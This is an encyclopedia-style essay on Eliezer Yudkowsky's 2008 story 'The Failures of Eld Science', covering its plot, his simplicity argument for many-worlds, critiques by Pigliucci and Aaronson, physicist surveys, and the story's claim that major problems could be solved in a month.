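# "The Failures of Eld Science": Yudkowsky's parable on why science moves slowly

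## The story, its setting and the errors its students name

*The Failures of Eld Science* is a short story that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, published on 12 May 2008. It takes place in a distant future where a secret society trains its members to reason well. A teacher there asks five students why twentieth-century physicists went more than thirty years without noticing something that, in Yudkowsky's view, followed directly from their own equations. The characters use "Eld science" to mean science as people practised it then. *Eld* is an old word for antiquity. The story is nearly all conversation, most of it attempts to explain the delay.

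Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a nonprofit that wanted machines smarter than humans to do good rather than harm. In the spring of 2008 he was writing almost daily for Overcoming Bias, a group blog. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, he and the economist Robin Hanson had been the blog's main authors since it launched in November 2006. In the comments on his March 2008 essay *To Spread Science, Keep It Secret*, a reader demanded to know why he was blogging instead of building AI. Yudkowsky answered that the institute had trouble finding staff and trouble with its public image, and that eight years of scattered attempts had fixed neither. He therefore planned to write full explanations from the basics, turn them into a book, and wait for teenagers to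 read it and come to work for the institute about seven years later.

The book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, came out in 2015. Yudkowsky had started the community site LessWrong in February 2009 with his Overcoming Bias posts as its first material, and the *Timeline of the rationality community* gives 5 March as the day posting opened. In *Rationality*, an online entry about the book, Rob Bensinger counts 333 essays in 26 sequences. The story opens the twentieth sequence, which Yudkowsky (2017), in *Science and Rationality*, describes as drawing conclusions about the strength of scientific institutions.

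*The Quantum Physics Sequence*, Yudkowsky's guide to his posts on quantum mechanics, gives 9 April 2008 as the start of the series. After a month of posts on physics, he concluded on 11 May that one interpretation of the theory, many-worlds, wins outright on present evidence. This raised the question of why such able people had missed it if the matter was so clear. He turned to that question on the blog the next day, in the fictional "The Failures of Eld Science".

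### The physics and the reasoning in the background

Quantum mechanics assigns a number, called an amplitude, to each possible arrangement of a system's parts. A particle that might be on the left or the right of a line usually has an amplitude for both, which physicists call a superposition. Schrödinger's equation, from 1926, governs how the amplitudes change. It is linear, so one can work out what happens to the "left" and "right" parts separately and then add the results.

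Linearity creates a problem when somebody measures the particle. Suppose a sensor shows LEFT when the particle is on the left and RIGHT when it is on the right. The sensor is also made of particles, so Schrödinger's equation should apply to it too. The result is a sum of two terms, one with the particle on the left and the sensor showing LEFT, and the other with the particle on the right and the sensor showing RIGHT. A physicist who reads the sensor is made of particles as well and becomes part of the sum, seeing LEFT in one term and RIGHT in the other. But people only ever see one reading, so physicists added a separate rule, called collapse, for an event that nothing in the equation produces. Under this rule, every term but one disappears at measurement, and the chance that a given term survives is the square of the size of its amplitude.

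In 1957 the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed doing without collapse. Both terms then persist, and each contains a physicist who sees one definite reading and has no practical way to detect the other. This is the many-worlds interpretation, which Yudkowsky thinks is plainly right, though many physicists reject it. The "over thirty years" in the story fits the gap between the quantum mechanics of the mid-1920s and Everett's proposal. The characters never name the idea during the lesson, so a reader who hasn't read the earlier posts learns only that the old physicists failed to see "it".

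The society judges the old physicists by the standard of Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian gives each hypothesis a probability before seeing new evidence (the prior), then uses Bayes's rule to revise it in light of that evidence. Yudkowsky gave an example in "Initiation Ceremony", the first story about the society, published on 28 March 2008. Three-quarters of the people in a room are women, and three-quarters of the women and half of the men belong to a certain heresy. The problem is to find the probability that a robed guide who professes the heresy is a man. The prior odds of man to woman are 1 to 3. Multiplying each side by the proportion of that sex who are heretics gives 1 × ½ to 3 × ¾, or 2 to 9, so the probability that the guide is a man is two-elevenths.

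Brennan, the young man who has to answer, gets this right at once. The guide tells him that the answer is one-sixth and lets the members laugh at him, but Brennan works through the calculation aloud, sticks to two-elevenths, and receives a novice's ring. He now belongs to the *beisutsukai* (improvised Japanese for "Bayes-users"), also known as the Bayesian Conspiracy.

### The lesson

*The Failures of Eld Science* is set in a classroom, where Brennan sits without robes or masks. His sensei is Jeffreyssai. Of the other four students, Taji and Hiriwa are the promising ones, Styrlyn is a politician from a rival society called the Cooperative Conspiracy, and Yin mostly teases. Brennan knows he owes his place to political connections. Jeffreyssai names Einstein, Schrödinger and von Neumann, says that none of them saw the answer in over thirty years, and asks how they failed.

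Hiriwa cannot understand the failure, since Newton had shown two and a half centuries earlier that one law could hold everywhere. This is as close as the students come to discussing the physics, in which many-worlds follows from applying the quantum laws to everything, including observers. She suggests that religion may have forbidden anyone to propose more universal laws, or that people may have held back out of respect for Newton. Jeffreyssai tells her to forget the horrors of ancient times and look for errors of thought. Taji adds that mistakes "hunt in packs", so there would have been several.

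Styrlyn offers the first real diagnosis, which is that humanity had put far too few people on the problem. Perhaps one person in a hundred thousand, he says, could have written out Schrödinger's equation from memory. Jeffreyssai accuses him of preaching his own society's doctrine and asks whether it would have helped to have the whole species, as it then was, debate quantum physics. Styrlyn stands by his answer. Jeffreyssai dismisses it as true but irrelevant, because the puzzle should not have needed a billion physicists.

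Taji turns to the working conditions of scientists, who spent their days on grant applications, taught undergraduates who would rather be elsewhere, and had to write thirty papers a year to win a permanent post. Yin objects that this describes the lower ranks. According to the tale, Schrödinger went to a villa for a month with his mistress and came back with his equation, and senior physicists could have arranged similar retreats had they wanted to. Taji concedes that administrative burdens were only a general obstacle, like the lack of training in probability theory and cognitive bias. Jeffreyssai wants him to continue the thought and asks what kind of system would burden its own people this way. Styrlyn answers that it would be a system that did not value their work.

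Brennan, who has been listening to the hints, answers that the physicists had no practical need to get quantum mechanics right. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, had a definite goal in the middle of a war, and the authorities cleared obstacles out of its way. Confusion about what quantum mechanics meant held up no technology, so nobody was desperate to resolve it. When his teacher, Jeffreyssai, asks whether he means that they simply did not try hard enough, Brennan adds that a use for a better theory would also have directed their curiosity and defined success. Jeffreyssai thinks the first version was closer to the truth and that Brennan's addition was a guess at what his teacher wanted to hear.

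He then gives his own diagnosis, which is that scientists of the period thought it acceptable to take thirty years to solve a problem. Their whole social process aimed at reaching the truth eventually, and a wrong theory could last until a generation of students had grown up with its replacement. He says that work expands to fill the time allowed for it, and that people can think important thoughts much faster if they expect to.

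Jeffreyssai reinforces this with a drill. He asks how long Brennan has to dodge a thrown knife, then how long he has to judge which of two attackers is more dangerous. The answer to both is less than a second. When he asks how long Brennan has to change his mind after a new argument shows that his precious theory is flawed, Brennan shouts "less than a second" again, and Jeffreyssai roars at him for repeating a pattern. Pressed for the true figure, Brennan refuses to answer until he has finished thinking, and Jeffreyssai praises him for it. Brennan then estimates between five minutes and an hour, because he would have to suspend judgment, gather the evidence afresh, and make sure he could honestly go either way. Jeffreyssai contrasts this with grant agencies that took six months to read a proposal. He also argues, from a count of the minutes available, that a month could be enough to solve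 a major scientific problem when the necessary evidence is already in.

Jeffreyssai says that none of the students had given the answer he had in mind, but that their answers were as reasonable as his, except for Styrlyn's. Even Hiriwa was partly right, he says, since proposing new theories had once been a sacred duty reserved for people of high status. He decides to test Brennan's theory about motivation on Brennan himself. He takes Brennan's seat, makes him stand at the front as the sensei, and gives him five minutes to say something brilliant.

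Brennan speaks thirty seconds before the limit. To stop being overawed by the old physicists' names, he had tried thinking of them as fools, though they were not. He concluded that they had trained for the wrong task. Scientists of that age published every major solution as soon as they had it, so students had no really confusing problems left to practise on. Taji adds that their training taught them to use existing science, which was hard enough to teach. When physicists who had known only settled knowledge met quantum theory, they felt the dismay of not knowing for the first time, and may have grabbed at unsatisfactory answers to make it stop. They were amateurs at resolving deep confusion, because a person did this once in a lifetime, with luck. Hiriwa observes that without probability theory even those who succeeded could not have explained how they had done it, and Styrlyn adds that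 each newcomer would have had to rediscover the rules from scratch.

### The flaw left as homework

"Acceptable," says Jeffreyssai, and heads for the door. But he has in mind at least one other major flaw that nobody has mentioned. He gives the students until the next day, or 480 waking minutes, to come up with a list of candidates that includes it.

Readers of the blog attempted the assignment too. After a few minutes' thought, one listed four flaws: credit for publication, which leads researchers to guard their work from rivals; permanent posts, which researchers keep even if they stop producing ideas; teaching material that lags behind new findings; and social pressure against unusual views. Another pointed to the habit of burying failures and negative results. A third suggested that many-worlds is hard to reconcile with how consciousness feels from the inside, and that physicists had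 cut themselves off from philosophers and writers with subtler ideas about consciousness. Perhaps the sharpest proposal was that the physicists did not know they were looking for a better theory. Jeffreyssai's students start out certain that the accepted view is wrong, so they can drop it instead of working to patch it.

Yudkowsky's next post, "The Dilemma: Science or Bayes?", appeared on the day the homework was due. According to his guide, it argues that the physicists had not strayed from the scientific method, and that science and Bayesian reasoning are different and sometimes give different answers. This could be the missing flaw, though Yudkowsky does not call it that in the guide.

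### Why the society keeps its discoveries secret

Brennan's second answer depends on the fact that the Conspiracies in his world hide what they discover. The public knows only what Eld science knew, and members of the society have to work out the rest for themselves. A student can therefore meet a great problem as its first discoverers did, with no answer to look up.

Yudkowsky had given another reason for secrecy in *To Spread Science, Keep It Secret*, which he posted on the same day as "Initiation Ceremony". Psychologists find that people value information more when they believe it is scarce. He argued that because anyone may study physics, the public assumes it cannot matter much, and people who want hidden truths join cults instead. If the books were kept in vaults behind frightening rituals, people would fight to read them. He added that he was not seriously proposing this, "at least,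 not at the moment", since medicine and other research need efficiency. The Alignment Forum's *Bayesian Conspiracy* entry describes the whole notion as "less than half in jest". The joke is older than the stories, since a 2006 blog post, *Finding good priors is a sloved issue!*, quotes Yudkowsky on a shadowy group that controls grants, tenure and "the illicit traffic in grad students".

Some readers objected to the proposal. A practising scientist replied to the essay that researchers depend on open review to catch their errors, and that science done in secret would lose its capacity for self-criticism. In a comment on the story, another reader worried that secrecy might benefit the person who breaks the norm of openness but harm the field as a whole. Several suggested ways to get the practice without keeping science secret, including code-breaking and games such as Zendo and Eleusis, in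 which players infer a hidden rule from examples. Others doubted that there was a shortage of open questions. In *[SEQ RERUN] The Failures of Eld Science*, a community rereading from 2012, one participant remarked that academics find plenty to work on.

### The next assignment

The students return in *Class Project*, the last of the fourteen posts in "Science and Rationality". Jeffreyssai now scorns the suggestion that they should try to do as well as Einstein, who took ten years to develop general relativity, his theory of gravity. "Too slow!" he says. For their examination, the five have one month to find, on their own, the correct theory of quantum gravity, one that joins quantum mechanics to general relativity.

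Four of them are appalled. Taji protests that Eld scientists worked on the problem for far longer than that, and Hiriwa replies with a shrug that they were also still arguing about many-worlds. Their time has already started, and the group silently picks Styrlyn as leader. He has everyone spend five minutes writing down ideas alone before sharing any. Taji would rule out every approach that Eld science tried, including string theory. Hiriwa wants a mathematics in which infinities cannot arise, and Yin, remembering an inscription in an abandoned city, wants to remove time from the equations. Styrlyn looks for a way to describe quantum states place by place, as general relativity describes the curvature of space. Brennan has only an obvious question, which is why the energy in quantum mechanics should be the same quantity as the energy that curves spacetime. After they think in silence for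 thirty-seven seconds, one of them says, "I have an idea…", and the story ends.

Yudkowsky later wrote more about the society. In "The Ritual", Jeffreyssai himself goes through the deliberate crisis of belief that Brennan mentions in the drill. A list of the series under the title *The Bayesian Conspiracy* includes a fifth story, "Final Words".

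## Many-worlds as the example of scientific failure

Jeffreyssai's lesson works only if the old physicists failed. He assumes that many-worlds is true and that people could have known it decades before Everett, and none of the students questions him. Yudkowsky argued for both points in the essays he posted around the story, above all in *The Dilemma*, which followed it.

### The argument from simplicity

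Yudkowsky contrasts two ways of judging a theory. Under the ideal he calls Science, a new theory wins acceptance by predicting something the old one did not and then passing the experiment. Many-worlds makes no such prediction against quantum mechanics with collapse, and it posits a vast number of worlds that nobody can see. Yudkowsky accepts that a physicist who waits for a test before reconsidering many-worlds is behaving correctly by this standard. He writes that physicists who hold out against it are "obeying the rules of Science."

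A Bayesian cannot simply wait for an experiment to decide between two theories. If both predict the evidence equally well, their relative odds still depend on the priors. Yudkowsky bases the priors on simplicity. Many-worlds has no collapse rule, so he thinks it is more probable than collapse theories even before any experiment. He chose physics as his example because he believed one could measure simplicity there instead of arguing about it, unlike in economics or medicine.

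The measure comes from Solomonoff induction, a mathematical scheme for prediction in which every hypothesis is a computer program. A program that is L bits long gets a prior of 2^(−L), so each additional bit halves it. The halving keeps the total within bounds, because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length and their probabilities cannot add up to more than one. Bayes's rule then gives:

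odds of collapse against many-worlds = (probability of the evidence under collapse ÷ its probability under many-worlds) × 2^(−extra bits in the collapse program)

Suppose the collapse rule takes 20 bits to write, which is only about two and a half characters of ordinary computer text. With equal fit, the fraction in brackets is 1, and 2^(−20) is 1 in 1,048,576, so collapse is about a million times less probable than many-worlds. Experiments could still offset this. A result that was 99% likely under collapse and 1% likely under many-worlds would multiply the odds in favor of collapse by 99, and three such independent results would almost cancel the deficit. The 20 bits are only an illustration. Yudkowsky says one could write both hypotheses as programs and count the lines, but he gives no count.

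In *Decoherence is Simple*, Yudkowsky argues that the number of worlds does not count against many-worlds. ("Decoherence" is the process by which the branches of a large system stop interfering with each other, and he uses the word as a name for many-worlds.) He says a hypothesis should be penalized for the length of its program, not for the memory the program needs to run. The other worlds follow from the equation, so nobody has to specify them one by one. Many people's first reaction is still that many-worlds must be the extravagant theory, and a 2018 article in Quanta Magazine later objected that it avoids collapse only "at the expense of making another universe." Yudkowsky points out that people once used Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, against the idea that nebulae were distant galaxies, because it added so many stars. He also imagines a spaceship that flies so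 far away that the expansion of the universe prevents any signal from returning. Claiming that it vanishes at that point would require adding a law to physics.

In *Decoherence is Falsifiable and Testable*, Yudkowsky adds that if no experiment separates the two theories, then collapse makes no new predictions relative to many-worlds either, so demanding new predictions favours whichever theory came first. He imagines a history in which physicists credited magnetism to angels. Somebody who later proposed keeping the equations and dropping the angels would be right despite having no new prediction to offer.

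This refutes the common complaints that unseen worlds in themselves count against a theory and that only the newer theory carries the burden of proof. It doesn't show that the many-worlds program is shorter.

### What each program would have to contain

The length of a program depends on the language. One reader of *The Dilemma* raised this at once, and saw only two ways to choose a language: by intuition, which brings back the vagueness the method was supposed to remove, or by finding out which language is cheapest to build a computer for. An interpreter can translate between any two general-purpose languages, so the lengths they assign differ by at most the size of the interpreter. But an interpreter can easily run to thousands of bits, which would outweigh a difference of 20 bits.

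Yudkowsky comes closest to answering this in *Decoherence is Simple*, where he argues that statisticians and AI researchers have tested which definitions of simplicity lead to good predictions, and that penalising a theory for the size of its universe has done badly. That is a reason to count program length, but it does not settle which language to write the programs in. He could make a better defence by arguing that the collapse program is just the many-worlds program with a subroutine added, so it should be longer in any reasonable language. This defence would depend on whether the many-worlds program works without that subroutine.

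The best-known difficulty for many-worlds concerns the Born rule, named after Max Born, by which physicists square amplitudes to predict what somebody will observe. Suppose the rule gives a particle a 90% chance of being on the left and a 10% chance of being on the right. Under many-worlds, both readings occur. If physicists repeat the measurement on a hundred such particles, there is a branch for every possible sequence of readings. In nearly all of these sequences, about half the readings are LEFT, yet real laboratories find about ninety. Counting branches therefore gives the wrong answer. Everett called the branches where the Born rule fails "maverick", and a defender of many-worlds has to explain why we should not expect to live in one.

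Physicists and others have tried to derive the Born rule from many-worlds. One approach uses decision theory to work out how a rational person would bet before a measurement. Hsu argued in *The measure problem in no-collapse (many worlds) quantum mechanics* (2015) that such derivations are circular, because they assume that the reasoner is not in a maverick branch. Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's co-blogger, proposed in *When Worlds Collide* (2003) that large branches disrupt very small ones, and that counting the surviving branches yields the Born rule with no new physics.

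If no derivation works, the many-worlds program needs extra code to locate an observer in a branch and weight that branch by its squared amplitude. A collapse program does much the same, then deletes the other branches. The programs then differ in length only by the code that deletes branches and determines when to do so. That difference may still favour many-worlds, but we can't infer odds of a million to one from it.

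Yudkowsky acknowledges the gap in *Decoherence is Falsifiable and Testable*, where he calls the origin of the Born probabilities the most notable criticism of the theory. He does not think it helps collapse, however. *Why Many-Worlds Is Not The Rationally Favored Interpretation*, a 2009 rebuttal on LessWrong, quotes him as saying there must be "a trillion better ways" to answer the question. The rebuttal argues that many of the rival interpretations, including many-worlds, are too unfinished to compare by program length.

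The assumption of equal fit can also be challenged, because some collapse theories make their own predictions. The best known is GRW, named after the physicists Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, who proposed it in the 1980s. It changes Schrödinger's equation so that each particle has a tiny chance of collapsing by itself, about once in 300 million years in the original version. A visible object has so many particles that some collapse almost at once and bring the rest with them. *Killer Collapse* (Sebens 2015) explains that GRW adds two constants to physics, one of which sets the rate of collapse, and that experiments have put upper limits on that rate. The dispute over GRW is therefore an ordinary scientific one, and patience about it is reasonable.

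In *Collapse Postulates*, Yudkowsky argues against collapse theories in general that none has any experimental support and that collapse would be unlike any other physical law. Among other oddities, it would be the only law that is random and the only one that sends an influence faster than light. The first point has held up, as Gibney (2025) reports in the *Nature* article *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* that no experiment has so far found evidence for changing Schrödinger's equation.

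### Two outside critics

Several readers thought the dilemma was false because scientists already care about simplicity. One remarked that Copernicus's system, when it first appeared, explained the available data no better than Ptolemy's and appealed because it was simpler. Yudkowsky argued that traditional training leaves people to judge simplicity by intuition. He still wanted scientists to demand experiments. He wrote that science began as a revolt against people who trusted their own armchair wisdom, and that the rule that only experiment decides still protects science from them. His example was Robert Aumann, a devout believer who proved a famous theorem about Bayesian reasoners and helped test the Torah for hidden prophecies. The test found none. Yudkowsky doubted that Aumann would be better off believing that Solomonoff induction had made such tests unnecessary.

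The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci went further and denied any conflict between science and Bayes. In his blog post *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Bayes and science* (2010), he says that many philosophers regard Bayesian reasoning as a successful model of how science works, which makes it an odd rival to science. After reading *The Dilemma*, he went back to *The Failures of Eld Science* to find the argument, but found a "bizarre, if somewhat amusing" dialogue, which he critically likened to Ayn Rand's political novel *Atlas Shrugged*.

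Pigliucci reconstructed the argument himself: scientists settle on whichever theory comes first, many-worlds is better on grounds such as simplicity or beauty, Bayes's theorem supports those grounds, and scientists who insist on evidence are therefore going against Bayes and should change their ways. He rejected nearly all of it. He said that the order of discovery should not matter in the long run, and that simplicity and beauty have often favoured the wrong theory. He also thought no Bayesian could settle the dispute, because the data do not change the priors.

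That last remark is true, but Yudkowsky's argument was about where the priors should start, as some of Pigliucci's commenters pointed out. One wrote that for any theory, people can invent several others that fit the same data, and that program length gives a reason other than taste to prefer some over others. Pigliucci had stopped reading before he reached the earlier posts that made this case. His historical objection is stronger. If judgments of simplicity have misled physicists before, then a judgment made without calculating program lengths deserves only modest confidence.

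Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who works on quantum computing, accepted much more of Yudkowsky's case. In his 2012 post *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*, he agrees that many-worlds is the straightforward reading of quantum mechanics if the theory applies to the whole universe and no new discovery changes that. He was answering those who treat doubters of many-worlds like people who still put the Earth at the centre of the solar system, and he saw two differences between the cases.

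Aaronson calls the inference to many worlds "brittle" because he can easily describe a discovery that would remove the other branches, whereas he can hardly imagine one that would put the Earth back at the centre. He mentions a proposed experiment to put an object into a superposition of two slightly different gravitational fields. If the expected interference failed to appear, that single result could remove the parallel worlds from physics. He expected quantum mechanics to pass, but no one had tested it in that regime, and physicists have met surprises at new scales before. He had wagered $100,000 that large quantum computers are possible, but he put the odds at about 50/50 that quantum mechanics holds all the way up to everyday objects and the gravity of the universe.

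The other difference concerns the charge of parochialism. A traveller outside the solar system could see that the Earth is one planet among several, but nobody can observe all the branches from outside. The nearest substitute, an interference experiment on a conscious person, raises unsolved questions about the mind. In *Interpretive cards*, Aaronson writes that many-worlds is clearly the best interpretation "as long as we leave ourselves out of the picture". This is the Born problem again, since a program that leaves us out makes no predictions about what we will see.

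Yudkowsky had already answered the point about future discoveries in an exchange with Aaronson, saying that possible evidence is not evidence. He is right that such evidence doesn't support any particular collapse rule. But Aaronson's doubt covers every way physics might change between a molecule and a planet, and a possibility that broad does not incur the penalty that a single detailed rule would. Here the two disagree about how far to trust an equation beyond the range where people have tested it.

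### What physicists believe now

The newest large survey does not show physicists coming to accept many-worlds, the story's answer. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,675 responses to an online questionnaire that *Physics Magazine* ran from July to September 2025. The Copenhagen interpretation, the textbook approach that grew out of the work of Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, got 35.7%. Many-worlds got 11%, which placed it second among the named interpretations but below both "other" and "no opinion". Anyone could take part, so the figures can't be taken as the views of physicists in general.

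*Nature* sent a survey to more than 15,000 researchers with recent papers involving quantum mechanics, and over 1,100 replied. Copenhagen received 36% and many-worlds 15%, according to Gibney. Only 24% of respondents thought their preferred interpretation was correct, while the others called it adequate or useful. Support for Copenhagen was lowest, at 20%, among people who had worked on the foundations of the subject. *Has Anything Changed?* (2025) describes a 2016 poll of 149 physicists in which many-worlds got 6%, but the samples differ too much to show a trend.

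A vote cannot settle the physics, and Yudkowsky would expect the majority to be wrong, but the replies raise a problem for his description of that majority. Among *Nature*'s Copenhagen supporters, 63% said that the wavefunction (the full set of amplitudes) is just information about the chances of different results, and 29% said that it represents something real. For the larger group, collapse may be only a change in what somebody knows. Yudkowsky's list of physical absurdities applies to collapse as a physical process, which many of these physicists do not believe in.

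Jeffreyssai's remark that wrong theories die out with a new generation can also be read as a prediction. More than two generations have passed since 1957. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) broke down *Nature*'s results by career stage and found a range of views at every age.

### Whether nobody saw it

"Not one of them saw it," Jeffreyssai says of the thirty years, and he includes Schrödinger. That is unfair to Schrödinger, who saw the idea five years before Everett published. In 1935 he followed his equation from a single atom up to a cat that was both alive and dead, although he offered the result as an absurdity. In a 1952 lecture in Dublin, he suggested that the alternatives in a quantum calculation might all really happen at once, adding that a quantum theorist would find the idea lunatic. He never built a theory on it, and the lecture was not printed until 1995.

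Others saw the problem with the standard account that the students are discussing, but they reached an answer that Yudkowsky rejects. In 1927 Louis de Broglie proposed that particles always have definite positions and that a "pilot wave" guides them. He gave the idea up after strong criticism. Five years later John von Neumann, another of the story's three names, published what many physicists took for a proof that no theory of this type could work. Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, pointed out a flaw in 1935, but almost nobody noticed. In 1952 the American physicist David Bohm revived the pilot wave and developed it into a working theory.

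The reception of Everett's theory is the best evidence of what held the subject back. Everett developed the theory in about two years as a graduate student at Princeton. His supervisor, John Wheeler, took a draft to Copenhagen in 1956, where Bohr's circle rejected it. Wheeler then had Everett cut the thesis heavily before it was published. By then Everett had left for a job in military research, and he never returned to academic physics. Few physicists discussed his idea until Bryce DeWitt promoted it in *Physics Today* in 1970.

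Historians mostly explain this by what the profession rewarded. After the war, Gibney recounts, physicists turned to the uses of quantum mechanics, with generous funding from the American government, and put off philosophical questions. David Kaiser, in *How the Hippies Saved Physics* (2011), adds that as classes grew, teachers replaced such questions with problems that students could solve by calculation. Olival Freire, in *The Quantum Dissidents* (2015), describes how work on the foundations of the theory could damage a career, because colleagues regarded it as philosophy or thought that Bohr had already dealt with it. These explanations are closer to Brennan's answer about practical need than to his teacher's complaint about slowness, since most physicists did not think there was an open question to work on.

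The whole answer probably wasn't available, either. Everett's 1957 paper did not explain in any detail why large objects never show interference between their branches, and physicists began to work out decoherence only in the 1970s and are still working on it. *Добро пожаловать в квантовую мультивселенную* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site, describes calculations in which the physicist Philipp Strasberg and colleagues solved Schrödinger's equation for a model of a complex isolated system. For slowly changing quantities measured only roughly, interference between different histories decreased exponentially as the number of particles grew, with no added collapse rule. Strasberg counts this in favour of many-worlds. The calculations do not explain where one branch ends and the next begins, or why observed probabilities follow the Born rule.

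## The claim that major problems could be solved in a month

Physicists in the 1930s lacked some of the physics that would have made many-worlds convincing, so their delay is weak evidence that they thought too slowly. But Jeffreyssai's claim about speed is more general, and he supports it with a calculation.

### Jeffreyssai's sum

In *The Failures of Eld Science*, Brennan guesses that a major problem should take a year to solve. Jeffreyssai suggests a month, provided that scientists already have enough experimental evidence to determine the answer, but not so much that they can get away with misinterpreting it. Brennan thinks a month is far too short. Thirty days of sixteen waking hours contain 28,800 minutes, enough for 5,760 original thoughts if each takes five minutes. Jeffreyssai asks whether even a major problem needs that many.

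Brennan asks whether anyone could work at that rate. Jeffreyssai says no, but points out that no single problem needs 5,760 insights either. He adds that "it has been done", presumably thinking of Schrödinger's month at the villa. But Schrödinger had studied de Broglie's proposal that particles behave like waves before that month began.

By this sum, even if only one thought in a hundred were useful, a physicist would have 57 useful thoughts in the month. But researchers spend most of their time on other work, such as learning the mathematics, calculating what an idea implies, and checking the calculation. An idea can take weeks to work out before it proves to be wrong, and four week-long detours would nearly use up the month. When Yudkowsky first posted the story, Hiriwa gave 28,800 minutes for the whole month and 19,200 for the waking hours. A reader pointed out that these figures would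 be correct only if her people's hours had 40 minutes.

Many insights also depend on earlier ones. Jeffreyssai allows for this when he sets the homework, telling the five students that it needs no more than 480 insights, "nor more than 96 insights in series". One student can have 96 five-minute thoughts in 480 minutes, and five students can have 480 between them. Adding students would raise the total, but it would not speed up a chain of thoughts that each build on the last. The risk of error also grows with the length of the chain. If each of 96 steps has a 99% chance of being right, the whole chain has a 38% chance, and at 95% per step the chance falls below 1%. People who reason this way need a way to catch mistakes as they go, which in science is usually an experiment.

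### How much evidence a good guess requires

Yudkowsky made a stronger argument about a week later in *Faster Than Science*. He describes academic science as inefficient at processing evidence, because whenever a bad argument changes scientists' minds, it takes an additional good argument to change them back. He also suspects that some physicists accept a new idea only when enough of their colleagues have.

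Yudkowsky's main point is about where theories come from. Under the ideal of Science, people can propose a hypothesis for any reason, and only the test counts. He imagines a robot that works a Ouija board using the digits of pi. If the board's suggestions kept passing experiments, there would be no reason to object under that ideal. In practice this would never work, because there are too many possible theories for random suggestions to find the right one.

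He takes as his example all the equations that one can specify in 32 bits, of which there are 2^32, or about 4.3 billion. Suppose that one of them is true and that all start out equally probable. Each bit of evidence for the true equation doubles its odds. Yudkowsky gives no figures for the evidence required, but they are easy to work out:

- reaching a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, takes log₂(2^32 ÷ 9) ≈ 29 bits
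- going from 10% to 90%, or from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 9 to 1, takes log₂(81) ≈ 6 bits

So a physicist with good reason to give the right equation one chance in ten already has more than four-fifths of the evidence needed to be 90% sure of it. The experiment that persuades everyone else supplies only the rest. Yudkowsky concludes that there is always a period, sometimes a short one, when a scientist can rationally know something that Science has not yet confirmed.

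Jeffreyssai's claim is about time, but this calculation only measures evidence. People can have enough evidence to determine an answer and still need a very long search to find it. For example, an encrypted message may contain enough information to identify its 32-bit key, but the obvious way to find the key is to try every possible one. At five minutes per key, that would take one person about 40,000 years without sleep. Physicists search far more cleverly, but we can't work out from the bits argument how long a clever search takes.

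The person who proposes the right theory may also have had less evidence than the calculation suggests, because many people make proposals. If a thousand physicists each proposed a different equation, the chance that one of them is right would be about a thousand times higher than for a single guess, an increase equivalent to about ten bits of evidence. Yudkowsky answers that such luck cannot explain someone who succeeds several times in a row, as Einstein did.

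### Einstein as the test case

Yudkowsky discusses Einstein at length in *Einstein's Speed*, which he posted the next day. Special relativity started from the idea that people in a closed room cannot tell how fast the room is moving. Einstein then tried to extend this idea to acceleration, so that they could not tell whether the room was accelerating one way or the rest of the universe was accelerating the other way. He also knew that an object's resistance to being pushed is always proportional to the pull of gravity on it. This suggested that gravity is a kind of inertia, and that a planet follows the straightest path available through curved spacetime.

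Einstein spent several years learning the mathematics of curved spaces, then wrote down the simplest theory with the properties he wanted. The theory accounted for a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain. According to Yudkowsky, Einstein used Mercury only to verify an answer he had already reached by reasoning, and he made no mistakes that he needed more data to correct. Yudkowsky still counts this as learning from evidence, because Einstein used the other laws of physics as data to work out what a new law ought to look like.

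Scott Aaronson replied in the comments that this wasn't quite what happened. From 1913 to 1915, a mistaken argument led Einstein to give up general covariance, the requirement that the laws of physics take the same form in all coordinate systems, and look for equations that worked well enough without it. One of the main reasons he returned to it was that his equations gave only half the observed drift of Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky answered, "Correction accepted." Another reader later added that Einstein's early prediction of how far the Sun bends starlight was also wrong, and that by luck no expedition measured the bending until he had fixed it.

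The correction removes the best evidence that somebody can reason through a long chain without data to catch the errors, but it doesn't erase Einstein's whole achievement. If his principles had cut four billion possible equations down to four, they would have supplied 30 of the 32 bits needed to identify the right one, which would have been an extraordinary feat. But someone picking one of the four at random would be wrong three times out of four, so he would still have needed a measurement to choose among them.

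Einstein's case also counts against the claim that a major problem could be solved in a month, though it is a good example of how little data a physicist can manage with. Astronomers had known about the drift in Mercury's orbit since the 1850s, so the evidence that corrected him was already available, as Jeffreyssai's condition requires. Einstein still needed years to solve the problem.

Yudkowsky himself warns against drawing too much from such cases. People remember whoever reached the truth first, often someone who reasoned successfully from very little evidence. We hear less about those who reasoned the same way and were wrong. He advises readers to use all the evidence they can get unless experiments are too costly or dangerous, and to remember the famous cases in which armchair reasoning failed. One reader asked what percentage of the scientists who tried Einstein's method had been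 right. Nobody gave a figure, but Einstein's own later career is not encouraging. He spent his last decades looking for a theory that would unify gravity and electromagnetism and account for quantum effects, and did not find one.

In *Einstein's Superpowers*, Yudkowsky argues that other people could learn to do what Einstein did. He had guessed in the earlier essay that at least six thousand living people have the raw intelligence to be a world-class genius. He thinks most of them never become Einsteins because they choose an unimportant problem, approach it from the wrong angle or give up too soon. A reader objected that Einstein may have avoided these mistakes because he was so able. Others stressed luck, including Einstein's friendship with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, who helped him with the geometry he needed. Yudkowsky's own account is also hard to reconcile with his character's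 claim, because he says that important work means banging your head on the problem "for years".

### Whether scientific communities are slow to change

Jeffreyssai's complaint about waiting for a new generation echoes a remark by the physicist Max Planck, which Yudkowsky quotes in *Faster Than Science*. Planck wrote that a new truth prevails because its opponents eventually die, rather than because they change their minds.

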